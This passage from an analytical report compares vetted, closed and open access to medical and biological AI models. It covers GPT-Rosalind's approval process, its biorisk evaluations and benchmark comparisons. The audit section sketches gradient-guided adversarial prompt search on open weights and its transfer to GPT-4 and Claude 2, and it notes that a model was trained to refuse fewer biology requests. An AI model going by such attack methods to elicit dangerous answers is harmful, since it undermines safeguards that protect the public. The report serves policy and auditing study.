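Critics reply that the same control lets the developer decide who studies the model. *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology*, a 2023 study, left out Med-PaLM because it was not available to the public. The terms attached to patient data can also restrict which models researchers test. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* faced this restriction because it used MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. Its list of candidate models has question marks in place of GPT-4's size and training data.

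A developer can share a good deal without releasing weights. The AMIE researchers published details of 120 cases along with the system's output, so other doctors can check whether the grading was fair, but they can't use those files to test the system on cases that Google did not choose. Products open to the public are easier to study, and independent researchers have tested ChatGPT Health.

A developer that hosts its model can correct it for every user, but can also change every user's protections. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a separate space for health conversations in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) and promised that health information would never flow from it into a user's other chats. Testing then showed that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside that space. In July, OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, but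 by default it had to ask permission first. For new connections since September, the default has followed the user's general plugin setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. This option is more permissive than "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", so it presumably lets ChatGPT read the records without asking each time.

Each change made the product more convenient, and many users may prefer it. But the January design was one of the safeguards OpenAI cited as a reason to trust the service, and it lasted about six months. Users can find the new settings on a help page, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell how often the model gives bad advice.

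In June 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but it didn't give the starting rate. A 71% fall from 10% would leave 29 million flagged responses per billion, while the same fall from 0.1% would leave 290,000. OpenAI also didn't report how many errors its monitors miss, or how many of the flagged errors could have hurt someone.

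Unless OpenAI reports possible harms, people outside the company may hear of them only when someone complains or sues. CBS News accompanied its report *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) with a video about a man who is suing OpenAI over alleged bad medical advice. One lawsuit is almost no evidence of how common such cases are. OpenAI could help answer that question by publishing the rate of flagged responses, a sample that physicians had checked, and the number of serious incidents it had confirmed. It could do this while keeping the weights on its own servers.

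## The case for access by vetting

A scientist making a vaccine and a person trying to make a weapon may both want to know why a virus won't grow in the laboratory. If they ask a public chatbot, its developer usually knows too little about either of them to treat them differently, so it has to help both or refuse both. Supporters of vetted access want the developer to find out who is asking, so that it can give the vaccine laboratory fuller answers than it gives the public. Open weights would also help the vaccine laboratory, but they would be available to the person trying to make a weapon too.

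OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* adds that advanced AI should give an advantage to the people who prevent and respond to biological threats. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first organisations in the programme it describes, builds software to catch dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous sequences would be little help with this work.

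Vetting works only if the developer can tell trustworthy applicants from untrustworthy ones reasonably well, and if the model offers something that a rejected applicant can't easily get elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is the most fully documented attempt at vetted access in the life sciences so far.

### How GPT-Rosalind reached more users

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model for early drug discovery, when scientists search the literature, choose a biological target and plan experiments. It lists the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among OpenAI's partners. In a test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the model predicted the function of unpublished RNA sequences. Its best-of-ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of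 human experts, judged against 57 earlier scores. People without approval could still get a free plugin that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

The biodefence programme followed in May. It offers sponsored access to developers working on problems such as outbreak detection. At the same time, OpenAI opened a separate route for selected US and allied government bodies. Early partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, an international coalition that speeds up the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. Developers in any country could apply, although ordinary customers still had to be in the United States.

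That restriction ended in June, when OpenAI released a stronger version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* announced access for eligible organisations worldwide and named the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk as a user. On 11 September, OpenAI ended the trial period, which it called a "research preview", and announced that published prices would apply from 5 October.

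On 15 October, OpenAI made a separate offer to university laboratories in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The offer provides up to 30 free seats for 12 months, according to Sina Finance (2026), but no API access, so a laboratory can't build the model into its own software. OpenAI's help page for the model, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, limits the offer to laboratories at US universities.

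By December 2026 there were four ways in:

| Route | Who can apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise or Business agreement | Eligible organisations worldwide | Paid use in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool; API use needs separate approval |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Up to 30 free seats for a year, without the API |
| Rosalind Biodefense Program | Universities, nonprofits, small and medium-sized companies and other research teams worldwide | Free API use for defensive projects |
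| Government access | Selected US and allied bodies | Use for approved public-health and biodefence work |

OpenAI also grants approval at two levels. Rosalind Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the 5.5 model under closer monitoring. Rosalind Research is for what OpenAI calls "frontier biological work". Only organisations approved for Research can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and so far OpenAI has given it to a limited number of them. An organisation with Discovery access needs another review to move up to Research. The June safety documents don't include these levels, so OpenAI probably added them as it let in more users.

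### What the restriction protects

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is only a little more capable than GPT-5.5, the general model that OpenAI built it from and distributes far more widely. In OpenAI's tests, the specialised model scored 27.5% on medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% on genomics, against 20.4%. The gap was larger on questions about real laboratory protocols, at 63.2% against 55.8%.

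The two models differ much more in what they will answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies on vetting users as the main safeguard. It also doesn't run the automatic answer-blocking filters that it uses for its more widely available flagship models. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI monitors for misuse using automated classifiers, information from customers and, in some cases, specialist review. An approved scientist can therefore get an answer that a public model would withhold, and any review may come afterwards.

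OpenAI bases its caution on biological evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for models that could contribute to severe harm. The 2025 version rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. A model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat is rated "Critical". OpenAI treats GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High and found it to be below Critical.

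Four of the six evaluations in the June system card test laboratory knowledge. One has 108 questions based on published protocols, each with a serious error introduced, and the model must supply the fix after being told how the experiment failed. Another is harder to answer from reading alone because scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, altered any that came from publications, and set three troubleshooting questions on each. The other two laboratory evaluations cover virology and the knowledge someone would need at each stage of creating a biological threat.

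The other two evaluations concern design. In the protein test, the model is given five very similar proteins, only one of which attaches to a given target, although AlphaFold 2 (an earlier structure-prediction program) suggests that all five should. The model has to find the one that works, using their predicted 3D structures, a computer and a web browser. OpenAI set 50% correct as the level that would cause concern, reasoning that biological projects have many steps and errors compound. A project that needs four such choices to be right has about a 6% chance of succeeding if each choice has a 50% chance of being right, and about a 66% chance if each has a 90% chance. In the DNA test, the model competes with a freely available design program. OpenAI set the level of concern at winning 80% of the comparisons, and the model scored well below that.

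GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all these evaluations except virology. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology or on making biological threats, and in those areas it did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the general model that uses roughly ten times as much computation to answer. OpenAI treats both GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5 as High. The evaluations are a good reason to be careful with all these models, but they can't explain why OpenAI vets only GPT-Rosalind's users. OpenAI must do so because GPT-Rosalind refuses fewer requests.

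For the next generation, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, keeps the four tests of laboratory knowledge and replaces the two design tests with four new ones. One concerns the protein shells of AAV, a virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells, and another concerns whether coronaviruses can enter cells through ACE2, the human protein to which the COVID-19 virus attaches. Researchers who develop gene therapies or watch for the next pandemic need these same skills, so it is hard to block the dangerous uses by topic.

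### What applicants have to show

OpenAI reviews organisations, and approved organisations decide which of their staff need the model. In *Request access*, OpenAI asked each organisation applying during the preview to show that it did legitimate research with clear public benefit. OpenAI also asked for a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, a named person accountable for safety, and secure systems that limited access to people with an approved need. The person who submitted the form had to pass an identity check with a government document.

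The current process has more steps. An employee with authority to represent the organisation verifies the organisation, describes the research and intended use, and submits the application. OpenAI checks that non-government applicants are genuine businesses or institutions and screens them for compliance problems. If OpenAI approves the application, the customer's verified owner or administrator must accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation. In Enterprise workspaces, the model is off by default, and the customer then switches it on for approved staff.

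Biodefence applicants must also describe how they will share their results, what budget they need and how they will handle biosecurity. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* prioritises projects with a clear plan for sharing what they produce.

Approved users may work with GPT-Rosalind only inside their own organisation. Those with API access can build internal research tools, but OpenAI doesn't allow them to put the model into a commercial product or offer it to outsiders through their own service. A company could use it to look for a new drug, for example, but not to run a drug-discovery website for other companies. OpenAI can ask questions, narrow an organisation's access or end it if the work no longer matches the approved purpose.

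### AlphaFold 3

Scientists had argued about restricted access two years earlier, over AlphaFold 3. This model predicts the three-dimensional structures that proteins form with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, described the method in detail in *Nature* in May 2024 but released neither the code nor the weights. Academics could use a free website, but it limited daily use and offered only a short list of small molecules, which left out most potential drugs.

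More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter of protest. They argued that researchers could not properly test the paper's claims or build on them without the code, and that *Nature* had failed to apply its own code-sharing policy. The journal's editors defended the exception, partly because they wanted companies to keep publishing their research in journals. Google DeepMind had by then promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

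It did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, and academics could request the weights, which Google granted at its sole discretion. Google aimed to answer requests within two or three working days. Its terms barred people from passing on the weights, using them commercially or training a similar model on the predictions.

Other groups had already begun releasing similar models. In September 2024 the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which by its own account placed small molecules correctly in 77% of cases on a standard test, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. Chai at first allowed only non-commercial use of the weights. In November, the same month that Google began accepting requests, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 under a licence that also allowed commercial use. AlphaFold 3 kept some lead on FoldBench, a later comparison covering many kinds of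 structure. But in 2025 the MIT group's Boltz-2 added estimates of how tightly a drug binds to its target, which AlphaFold 3 does not provide.

The restriction on AlphaFold 3 therefore held back academics for about four months and companies for about six. It may also have sped up work on alternatives by giving drug companies and academics a strong reason to want a model Google didn't control. The alternatives were much easier to build because the *Nature* paper explained the method and most of the training data came from a public archive of protein structures.

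### Pathology models

Developers of pathology models usually share the weights, but only with people who apply. Like Google's CXR Foundation, these models produce embeddings, which a hospital or researcher can use to train a tool that grades a tumour or predicts a mutation. The Mahmood Lab at Mass General Brigham and Harvard released UNI in March 2024. Microsoft, the US health system Providence and the University of Washington released Prov-GigaPath in May, and Microsoft and the pathology company Paige released Virchow2 in August.

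To get UNI or Virchow2, a researcher applies through Hugging Face with an institutional email address, agrees to non-commercial use and promises not to share the weights. This vetting is much lighter than OpenAI's review. It mainly keeps out anonymous users and stops companies from building products without a separate deal.

Here too, less restricted models soon followed. The French company Bioptimus released H-optimus-0 in July 2024 under a licence that permits commercial use, and reported results as good as those of the leading models. In April 2025 the Dutch-Swiss company Kaiko released Midnight-12k under similarly permissive terms. Kaiko trained it on about 12,000 slides from a public cancer archive, compared with 3.1 million for Virchow2, and reported that the model matched Virchow2 on average.

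| Restricted model | Release | Comparable model with commercial use allowed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | About 6 months |
| UNI | March 2024 | H-optimus-0, July 2024 | About 4 months |
| Prov-GigaPath | May 2024 | H-optimus-0, July 2024 | About 2 months |
| Virchow2 | August 2024 | Midnight-12k, April 2025 | About 8 months |

These intervals are rough, because they depend on which tests are included and rest mostly on the newer developers' own results. Still, anyone who restricts a model of this kind should probably plan for the restriction to matter for months rather than years. That can be long enough to find serious faults or to give biodefence laboratories a head start.

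GPT-Rosalind has now been restricted for almost eight months. Nobody outside OpenAI knows enough about how it was built to copy it as others copied AlphaFold 3, but a rival wouldn't need to, because most of its ability comes from a general model. The feature OpenAI restricts is that it refuses fewer requests. How long vetting remains useful therefore depends on how good open-weight general models are at biology once someone has removed their refusals. Outsiders can test part of this because BixBench and LABBench2, two of the benchmarks OpenAI used at the April launch, are public.

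### Objections to developers as gatekeepers

Good credentials don't guarantee good intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The laboratory would have looked like an ideal applicant. OpenAI demands insider-risk controls to address this problem, and its monitoring might catch some misuse that an employer misses. But OpenAI has reduced automatic blocking for the users it approves, so a mistake in vetting could do more harm than a bad account on the public service.

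Critics can also fairly complain that the criteria are vague. "Clear public benefit" and "strong governance" leave much to the reviewer's judgement, and a small company can't tell how elaborate its safety procedures have to be. OpenAI could reply that a precise checklist would help dishonest applicants to pass, and that a university and a drug company need different procedures. Those reasons justify some discretion, but OpenAI could still publish anonymised examples of applications it accepted and rejected.

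A rejected applicant has few options. The help page directs people with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in their notice or contact support, and warns that a new application may not succeed either. The biodefence programme accepts revised proposals, but OpenAI doesn't give detailed feedback on rejected ones, citing the number of applications. None of these documents offers an appeal to anyone outside the company.

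OpenAI's announcements, application pages and help page for GPT-Rosalind give no approval rate, number of applicants or typical waiting time, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether the company rejects one applicant in twenty or most of them, or whether universities wait longer than drug companies. OpenAI has published some figures for a different programme, which gives academics free use of ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 seats, for an initial 10,000 seats that the company assigned by lottery among eligible applicants. In November it offered another 50,000 grants on a first-come, first-served basis, according to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. Those figures measure demand for a free product and cannot be used to judge how strict the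 safety review for GPT-Rosalind is, but they suggest that publishing such numbers would not be much of a burden.

The way access developed gives some support to the worry that vetting favours rich institutions and certain countries. Ordinary customers outside the United States waited about two months longer than American ones, and the free academic plan still covers only American universities. A good laboratory in Nairobi or Dhaka may lack the compliance department and strong access controls that a large drug company already has, and it would have to pay unless it qualified for the biodefence programme.

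OpenAI has dealt with part of this. It opened the biodefence programme worldwide from the start, and since June it has offered qualified organisations without an Enterprise account a workspace that it manages. But free seats can come with weaker terms. OpenAI warns that the privacy and security arrangements in its Enterprise contracts do not automatically apply to the academic plan. The company could do more for poorer laboratories by helping them meet the security requirements, or by letting a trusted university or public-health institute vouch for them.

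The hardest objection to answer is that vetting lets a developer choose its own critics. A scientist who suspects that GPT-Rosalind gives dangerous or wrong advice needs OpenAI's approval to test it. The access rules cover beneficial research and safe use, but they don't set out a route for people whose purpose is to find fault with the model. Even an approved user who probed the model for dangerous answers might trigger a review, since OpenAI watches for activity that doesn't fit the approved purpose.

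These documents contain no evidence that OpenAI has rejected anyone for being critical. OpenAI also works with outside testers before releasing models, and with government bodies including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and says their findings inform its approach. Government bodies are harder to ignore than a lone academic, but the company still decides which tests an outsider can run on a model that only it holds. *Nature*'s readers had a similar problem with AlphaFold 3, and could check it properly only after Google released the code and weights.

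One remedy would be to let someone other than the developer decide who gets access. The US National Institutes of Health already does something like this for sensitive genetic data. Committees of government staff, not the scientists who collected the data, rule on requests, and the agency has published how many they approve. A similar committee could decide which researchers may test a restricted model and hear appeals from those the developer has turned down. It would need staff who understand biological risks, and it might well be slower than OpenAI. The developer could still suspend an account in an emergency, as long as it had to explain the decision to the committee afterwards.

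## Whether open models match closed ones on clinical work

If open models do clinical work as well as closed ones, a health service that insisted on open weights would lose little. But if open models miss diagnoses that closed models catch, insisting on open weights would harm patients, and supporters would have to show that local control and outside scrutiny prevent at least as much harm.

In November 2026 Ant Group reported that LingSante-3.1-flash, which anyone can download, had scored higher than OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, a test that OpenAI created.

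### How HealthBench Professional scores an answer

HealthBench Professional has 525 cases, each a conversation like one a clinician might have with a chatbot. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a paper that ranks medical models on several tests, physicians wrote a rubric for each case listing what a good answer should include and avoid.

The approach comes from OpenAI's original HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the test's 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checks whether an answer meets each one. Each criterion adds or subtracts points according to its importance.

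Suppose a doctor asks how to treat a urinary infection in a pregnant patient. A rubric might give 8 points for naming an antibiotic that is safe in pregnancy, 5 for asking about allergies and 3 for recommending a urine culture, and subtract 9 for suggesting a drug that could harm the fetus. An answer can earn at most 16 points. One that names a safe drug and recommends a culture gets 11 out of 16, or 69%. If it also offers a harmful drug as an alternative, it drops to 2 out of 16, or 13%.

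HealthBench Professional scores answers out of 100 after adjusting for length, because a long answer can gain points by mentioning everything that might be relevant. The score measures how well an answer covers what physicians decided beforehand was important.

### LingSante's scores

Ant's AI research lab put the results on LingSante's model card. Le Fil IA's *Ant Group publie LingSante-3.1-flash, un modèle MoE à poids ouverts* (2026) lists them, including two tests on which LingSante trails:

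| Test | Who created it | LingSante-3.1-flash | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI | 65.72 | GPT-6 Astra 64.18; Claude Opus 5.5 61.19 |
| MedQA | Academic researchers | 94.50 | 97.33 for the top scorer |
| DxFiles | InclusionMed | 56.09 | Gemini 4 Argon 73.40 |

Faisal notes that the headline numbers come from Ant itself. The lead over GPT-6 Astra is 1.54 points, which is small for a test of this size. If the difference between two models' scores varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 525 cases would have a standard error of 25/√525, or about 1.1 points, and a lead of 1.54 could well be due to chance. The lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is about three times as large and harder to attribute to chance, though both closed models' developers had released newer ones by the time Ant published.

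It is still impressive that a downloadable model matched GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, OpenAI's own test. But the test covers only part of what Ant's users need. Physicians wrote it in English, and it doesn't cover guidelines specific to China, where Ant runs its consumer health app.

Gemini 4 Argon solved 229 of the 312 cases in DxFiles and LingSante solved 175, a gap much too large to be chance. The cases are adapted from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital work through difficult diagnoses. The model reads each case without the final diagnosis and has to supply one with reasons. A case counts as solved only if the main diagnosis is right and the model makes no unsupported diagnostic claims.

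InclusionMed keeps the test private, so its own team presumably ran it. ifanr's *全球首个医疗健康 AI 独立评测与分析平台InclusionMed 正式上线* (2026) reports that researchers from 29 institutions, including Stanford, Harvard and Ant Group, built the platform. Ant therefore has an interest in how InclusionMed ranks models, but it seems unlikely that the team designed DxFiles to favor a model that did so badly on it.

InclusionMed also publishes an index, the plain average of DxFiles and four public tests. LingSante came fifth of 23 entries on the index, behind four closed models. That ranking supports Ant's claim to have the best open medical model, but not the claim, which Faisal also reports, that only GPT-6 Astra is better overall.

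Faisal found one score from a tester with no connection to Ant. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave LingSante 23.3% on a test of medical reasoning over long documents. We can't use this score to compare open and closed models without the scores of LingSante's rivals on the same test, even though it looks low.

### Two multilingual comparisons

Researchers who don't sell a model have less reason to choose flattering tests. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 12 closed and 44 open-weight models on their test, GlobMed-Bench. They translated six existing sets of questions to cover 12 languages in all. Some sets came from medical exams, and others asked whether one medical statement follows from another. Four of the languages (Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu) have relatively little text for a model to learn from.

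The best closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 77.25% of questions correctly. The best open one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, answered 74.74%, with DeepSeek-R1 just behind. The 2.5-point gap is small, but the study's set-up probably understated what closed models could do, because Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to "minimal" and left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's stronger model of the same generation.

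*HealMed* (2026) reaches a very different result with questions from the same six sources. Its developers took most of their translations from the GlobMed project, and two medical experts reviewed each one and corrected it where necessary. The developers tested 14 models in nine languages, and the five closed models ranked highest. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the closed models averaged between 79% and 84%, while none of the other models scored above 60%.

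The gap between open and closed models was 2.5 points in one study and at least 19 in another, although the questions were similar. Part of the difference arises because Yang and colleagues' figures average over all 12 languages, and open models do better in English or Spanish than in Zulu. The choice of models probably matters more. HealMed's open models, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-32B, came out in 2024 and 2025, while its closed ones included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 from 2026. HealMed also left out the three models that led the open group on GlobMed-Bench. It is therefore weak evidence about the best open models of 2026.

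This study is better evidence about the mid-sized models that a hospital could run, and it complicates the argument that open weights help poorer countries most. The three medically trained models it tested, including Google's MedGemma, did between 13.6 and 20.8 points worse in the lower-resource languages than in the others. On open-ended questions, where an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 did about as well in Thai, Swahili and Zulu as in the higher-resource languages, while all eight open models did worse. A clinic that talks to patients in Zulu would have had good reason to prefer the closed model.

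The language gap may be fairly easy to narrow, though. Yang and colleagues trained small open models, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on medical text in the test languages. Performance rose by nearly 40% on average compared with the same models without this training, and in some low-resource languages it more than tripled. Anyone with the weights can do this without waiting for the developer to improve support for a language such as Zulu.

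### Decisions about cancer treatment

Exam questions usually supply all the information needed to answer them, but doctors often have to work out what is missing. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four closed and five open-weight models could do this, using 2,005 decisions about cancer care.

Of these decisions, 1,586 come from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, and the other 419 come from published reports of individual bowel-cancer patients. One type of guideline question describes a patient whose bowel cancer has spread but leaves out whether the tumour carries certain mutations, and the right response is to ask for the test result before recommending a drug. A program with fixed rules marked the answers, rather than an AI judge, and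 two oncologists who checked a sample of 225 largely agreed with it.

The best closed model scored 0.372 out of 1, and the best open model scored 0.325. The difference is 0.047, which is 14.5% of the open model's score. The percentage makes the closed model sound more useful than it was, since both scored well below 0.5. The closed model also recommended more contraindicated treatments, meaning ones the patient should not have.

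A model with a higher score can therefore make dangerous mistakes more often. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed, made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other seven models, for example by recommending treatment when they should have asked for more information. But those seven included two closed models and all five open ones. Zhang and colleagues blame tuning that makes a model decisive, which developers could apply to open or closed models.

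For 42.1% of the questions, none of the nine models gave the right answer. The share was 66.4% for the patient reports, but these counted the treating doctor's decision as the right answer, and doctors tend to publish unusual cases. The 35.7% share for guideline questions is a fairer measure. A hospital would have gained nothing on those 35.7% by choosing one model over another.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that model quality is no longer the main obstacle to clinical use, which is odd given that every model did so badly on the test and better ones would presumably help. Their case is stronger for building systems that recognise when a question is beyond the model and pass it to a doctor. A hospital needs this whether the model is open or closed.

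### How far behind open models are in general

Medical comparisons take months to carry out and publish, and by then newer open and closed models are available. General benchmarks are more up to date. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones.

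The lag used to be much longer, even when headlines suggested that open models had caught up. In 2025 Buckley and colleagues at Harvard published *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on 92 hard cases from the same journal series that DxFiles uses. An earlier study had tested GPT-4 on 70 of them. Llama's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 70% of those cases and GPT-4's in 64%, a difference of about four cases. But Meta released Llama 3.1 some 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the open model had matched a fairly old closed one.

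A three-month lag may matter little to a hospital that takes six months to test any new model. But few hospitals can run the best open models, including LingSante. On GlobMed-Bench, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 2.5 points below the best closed model, while the smaller gpt-oss-20B scored 67.37%, about 10 points below it. Many hospitals face the 10-point gap unless they rent a server for the larger model.

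### Leaked test questions

Developers train language models on much of the public web, which includes many of the tests researchers use to judge them. A model trained on a question and its answer can answer it correctly without being able to solve a similar problem for a real patient.

MedQA is the most obvious worry because its questions have been public for years. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin became the first model to score 100% on it (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Clinicians who reviewed MedQA for Google's 2024 paper *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* judged about 7% of the questions unfit for use, because information was missing or the official answer was wrong. A model with no exposure to the test should lose a few marks on those questions. If OpenEvidence used the original answers, a perfect score is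 almost as good a sign of exposure to the test as of medical knowledge. LingSante's 2.8-point deficit on MedQA therefore deserves little attention.

Keeping a test private helps, but models may still have seen its cases elsewhere. InclusionMed's version of the DxFiles cases is private, while the original cases and their diagnoses are in a famous journal. Some of Gemini 4 Argon's lead could come from Google having trained on more of that journal than Ant did. Buckley and colleagues checked for memorization by including 22 cases published after Llama's training data ended. Llama did about as well on them, with 73% correct, so memory probably didn't explain its result. Splitting DxFiles scores by publication date in the same way would show how much of the 17-point gap comes from memory.

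A developer can train a model on thousands of conversations and rubrics similar to those in HealthBench Professional without using any of its test cases. The training may make the model better at helping doctors, or only better at writing answers that earn points. Either explanation would fit LingSante's high HealthBench score and low DxFiles score.

Publishing the weights without the training data doesn't solve this problem, so readers have to trust Ant, as they do OpenAI, that its model had not seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues offer a more practical remedy, a program that writes new questions whenever the cancer guidelines change. Models trained before a change can't have memorised the decisions that depend on it.

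### Medical training or a newer general model

A hospital that wants an open model also has to choose between a medically trained one and a newer or larger general one. General models scored highest among open models in both multilingual studies. The only three open models to pass 70% on GlobMed-Bench were general ones, although Yang and colleagues also tested several built for medicine. In HealMed, Qwen3-32B, a general model, had the highest overall accuracy of the nine that weren't closed. It beat MedGemma, a medical model of nearly the same size, and another medical model with more than twice as many parameters.

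LingSante is the best evidence on the other side, since this medical model outscored leading general ones on HealthBench Professional. But it is new and very large, so it isn't clear how much of its score comes from medical training. Researchers could find out by running the same tests on Ling-3.1-flash, the general model Ant built it from. Similar comparisons of other models have had mixed results. Google's medical training clearly helped MedGemma 2 with clinical formulas, but the first large MedGemma did slightly worse on HealthBench than the general model it was built from.

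Specialised models can also be poor at other work a hospital might want from them. LingSante scored 26.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of completing tasks through the command line, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open general model, scored 67.2. This gap could matter for an agent that has to pull records from several systems, though it hardly matters for answering a doctor's questions. Medical training seems most worthwhile for small models, for languages that general developers neglect, and for narrow tasks where a hospital can measure the improvement itself.

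### From test scores to patients

GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* have warned that current benchmarks don't reflect the complexity of real clinical work. They want standard tests built around clinical tasks before hospitals deploy the most capable systems. None of the comparisons above tracked patients. A doctor may ignore a bad answer or fail to notice a good one, so a model that scores two points higher on an exam may make no difference to patient care.

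A trial could settle the question by giving clinicians the same assistant, running on an open model for some patients and a closed one for others, but it would have to be large. If 4% of patients suffered a serious treatment error with one model and 3.5% with the other, researchers would need about 23,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and both models would be out of date by the time the trial finished.

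A hospital can compare an open and a closed model much more cheaply by running both on the same few hundred of its past cases. Where the models disagree, doctors who don't know which model gave which answer can judge which is better and mark any advice that could have caused harm. This wouldn't measure outcomes either, but the cases would be the hospital's own and neither developer would have seen them.

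## Who can audit a medical model, and with what access

An audit is a test of a model by people who do not work for its developer and who can publish what they find. A hospital that runs a few hundred past cases through a model it might buy is carrying out a small audit. Outsiders can audit a model without its weights, although supporters of open weights often argue otherwise and are right for some questions. The best-known audit of a hospital prediction model used only the model's scores and the hospital's own records, and the most discussed audit of 2026 examined a product whose weights OpenAI has never released.

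### What each kind of access can reveal

Much of the later work on auditing uses the framework in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, an auditor sends questions and reads the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal computations, and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access lies in between, and might show the auditor, for example, the probability the model assigned to each word. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

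That last heading also includes deployment details. In medicine it makes sense to treat records of real use separately, because hospitals, rather than developers, often hold them.

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | How often a model or product fails on chosen cases | Why it fails, and failures that no test case triggers |
| Weights and internal workings | Where in the model an error arises, and what the model does after fine-tuning or a strong attack | What the model learned from, and how a product built on it behaves |
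| Training data and documentation | Whether test questions leaked into training, which patients the data leaves out, and which faults the developer knew about | How the finished model behaves, unless the auditor also tests it |
| Records of real use | What people ask, what they do with the answers and what happens to them | The cause of an error inside the model |

White-box access helps most when an auditor is looking for rare failures. An auditor using an API to test whether a model will recommend a lethal dose has to guess which wordings might work. With the weights, a program can calculate how each small change to the prompt would affect the chance of the bad answer, make the most promising change and repeat. This often produces strings of nonsense that no human would have tried. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by first developing them on an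 open model, so open weights can also help people audit closed models.

Internal access can also give some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but can't try every question. A white-box auditor can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the information it would need to tailor its answers. An auditor could run the same test for a patient's race or insurance status. If the classifier succeeded, that would be weaker evidence that the problem exists, since a model can represent information without using it.

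*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access, which lets them see only a model's answers, because the results show how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access also carries less risk for the developer than deeper access.

People long argued about how much access auditors need mostly from examples. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured it by training small neural networks to act as auditors. Across three tasks, they varied each auditor's size, its access to the model's internals and the number of queries it could make.

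In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference in the model's answers, which the auditor can already see.

Access mattered much more for catching a developer that cheats by giving the auditor the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries it made.

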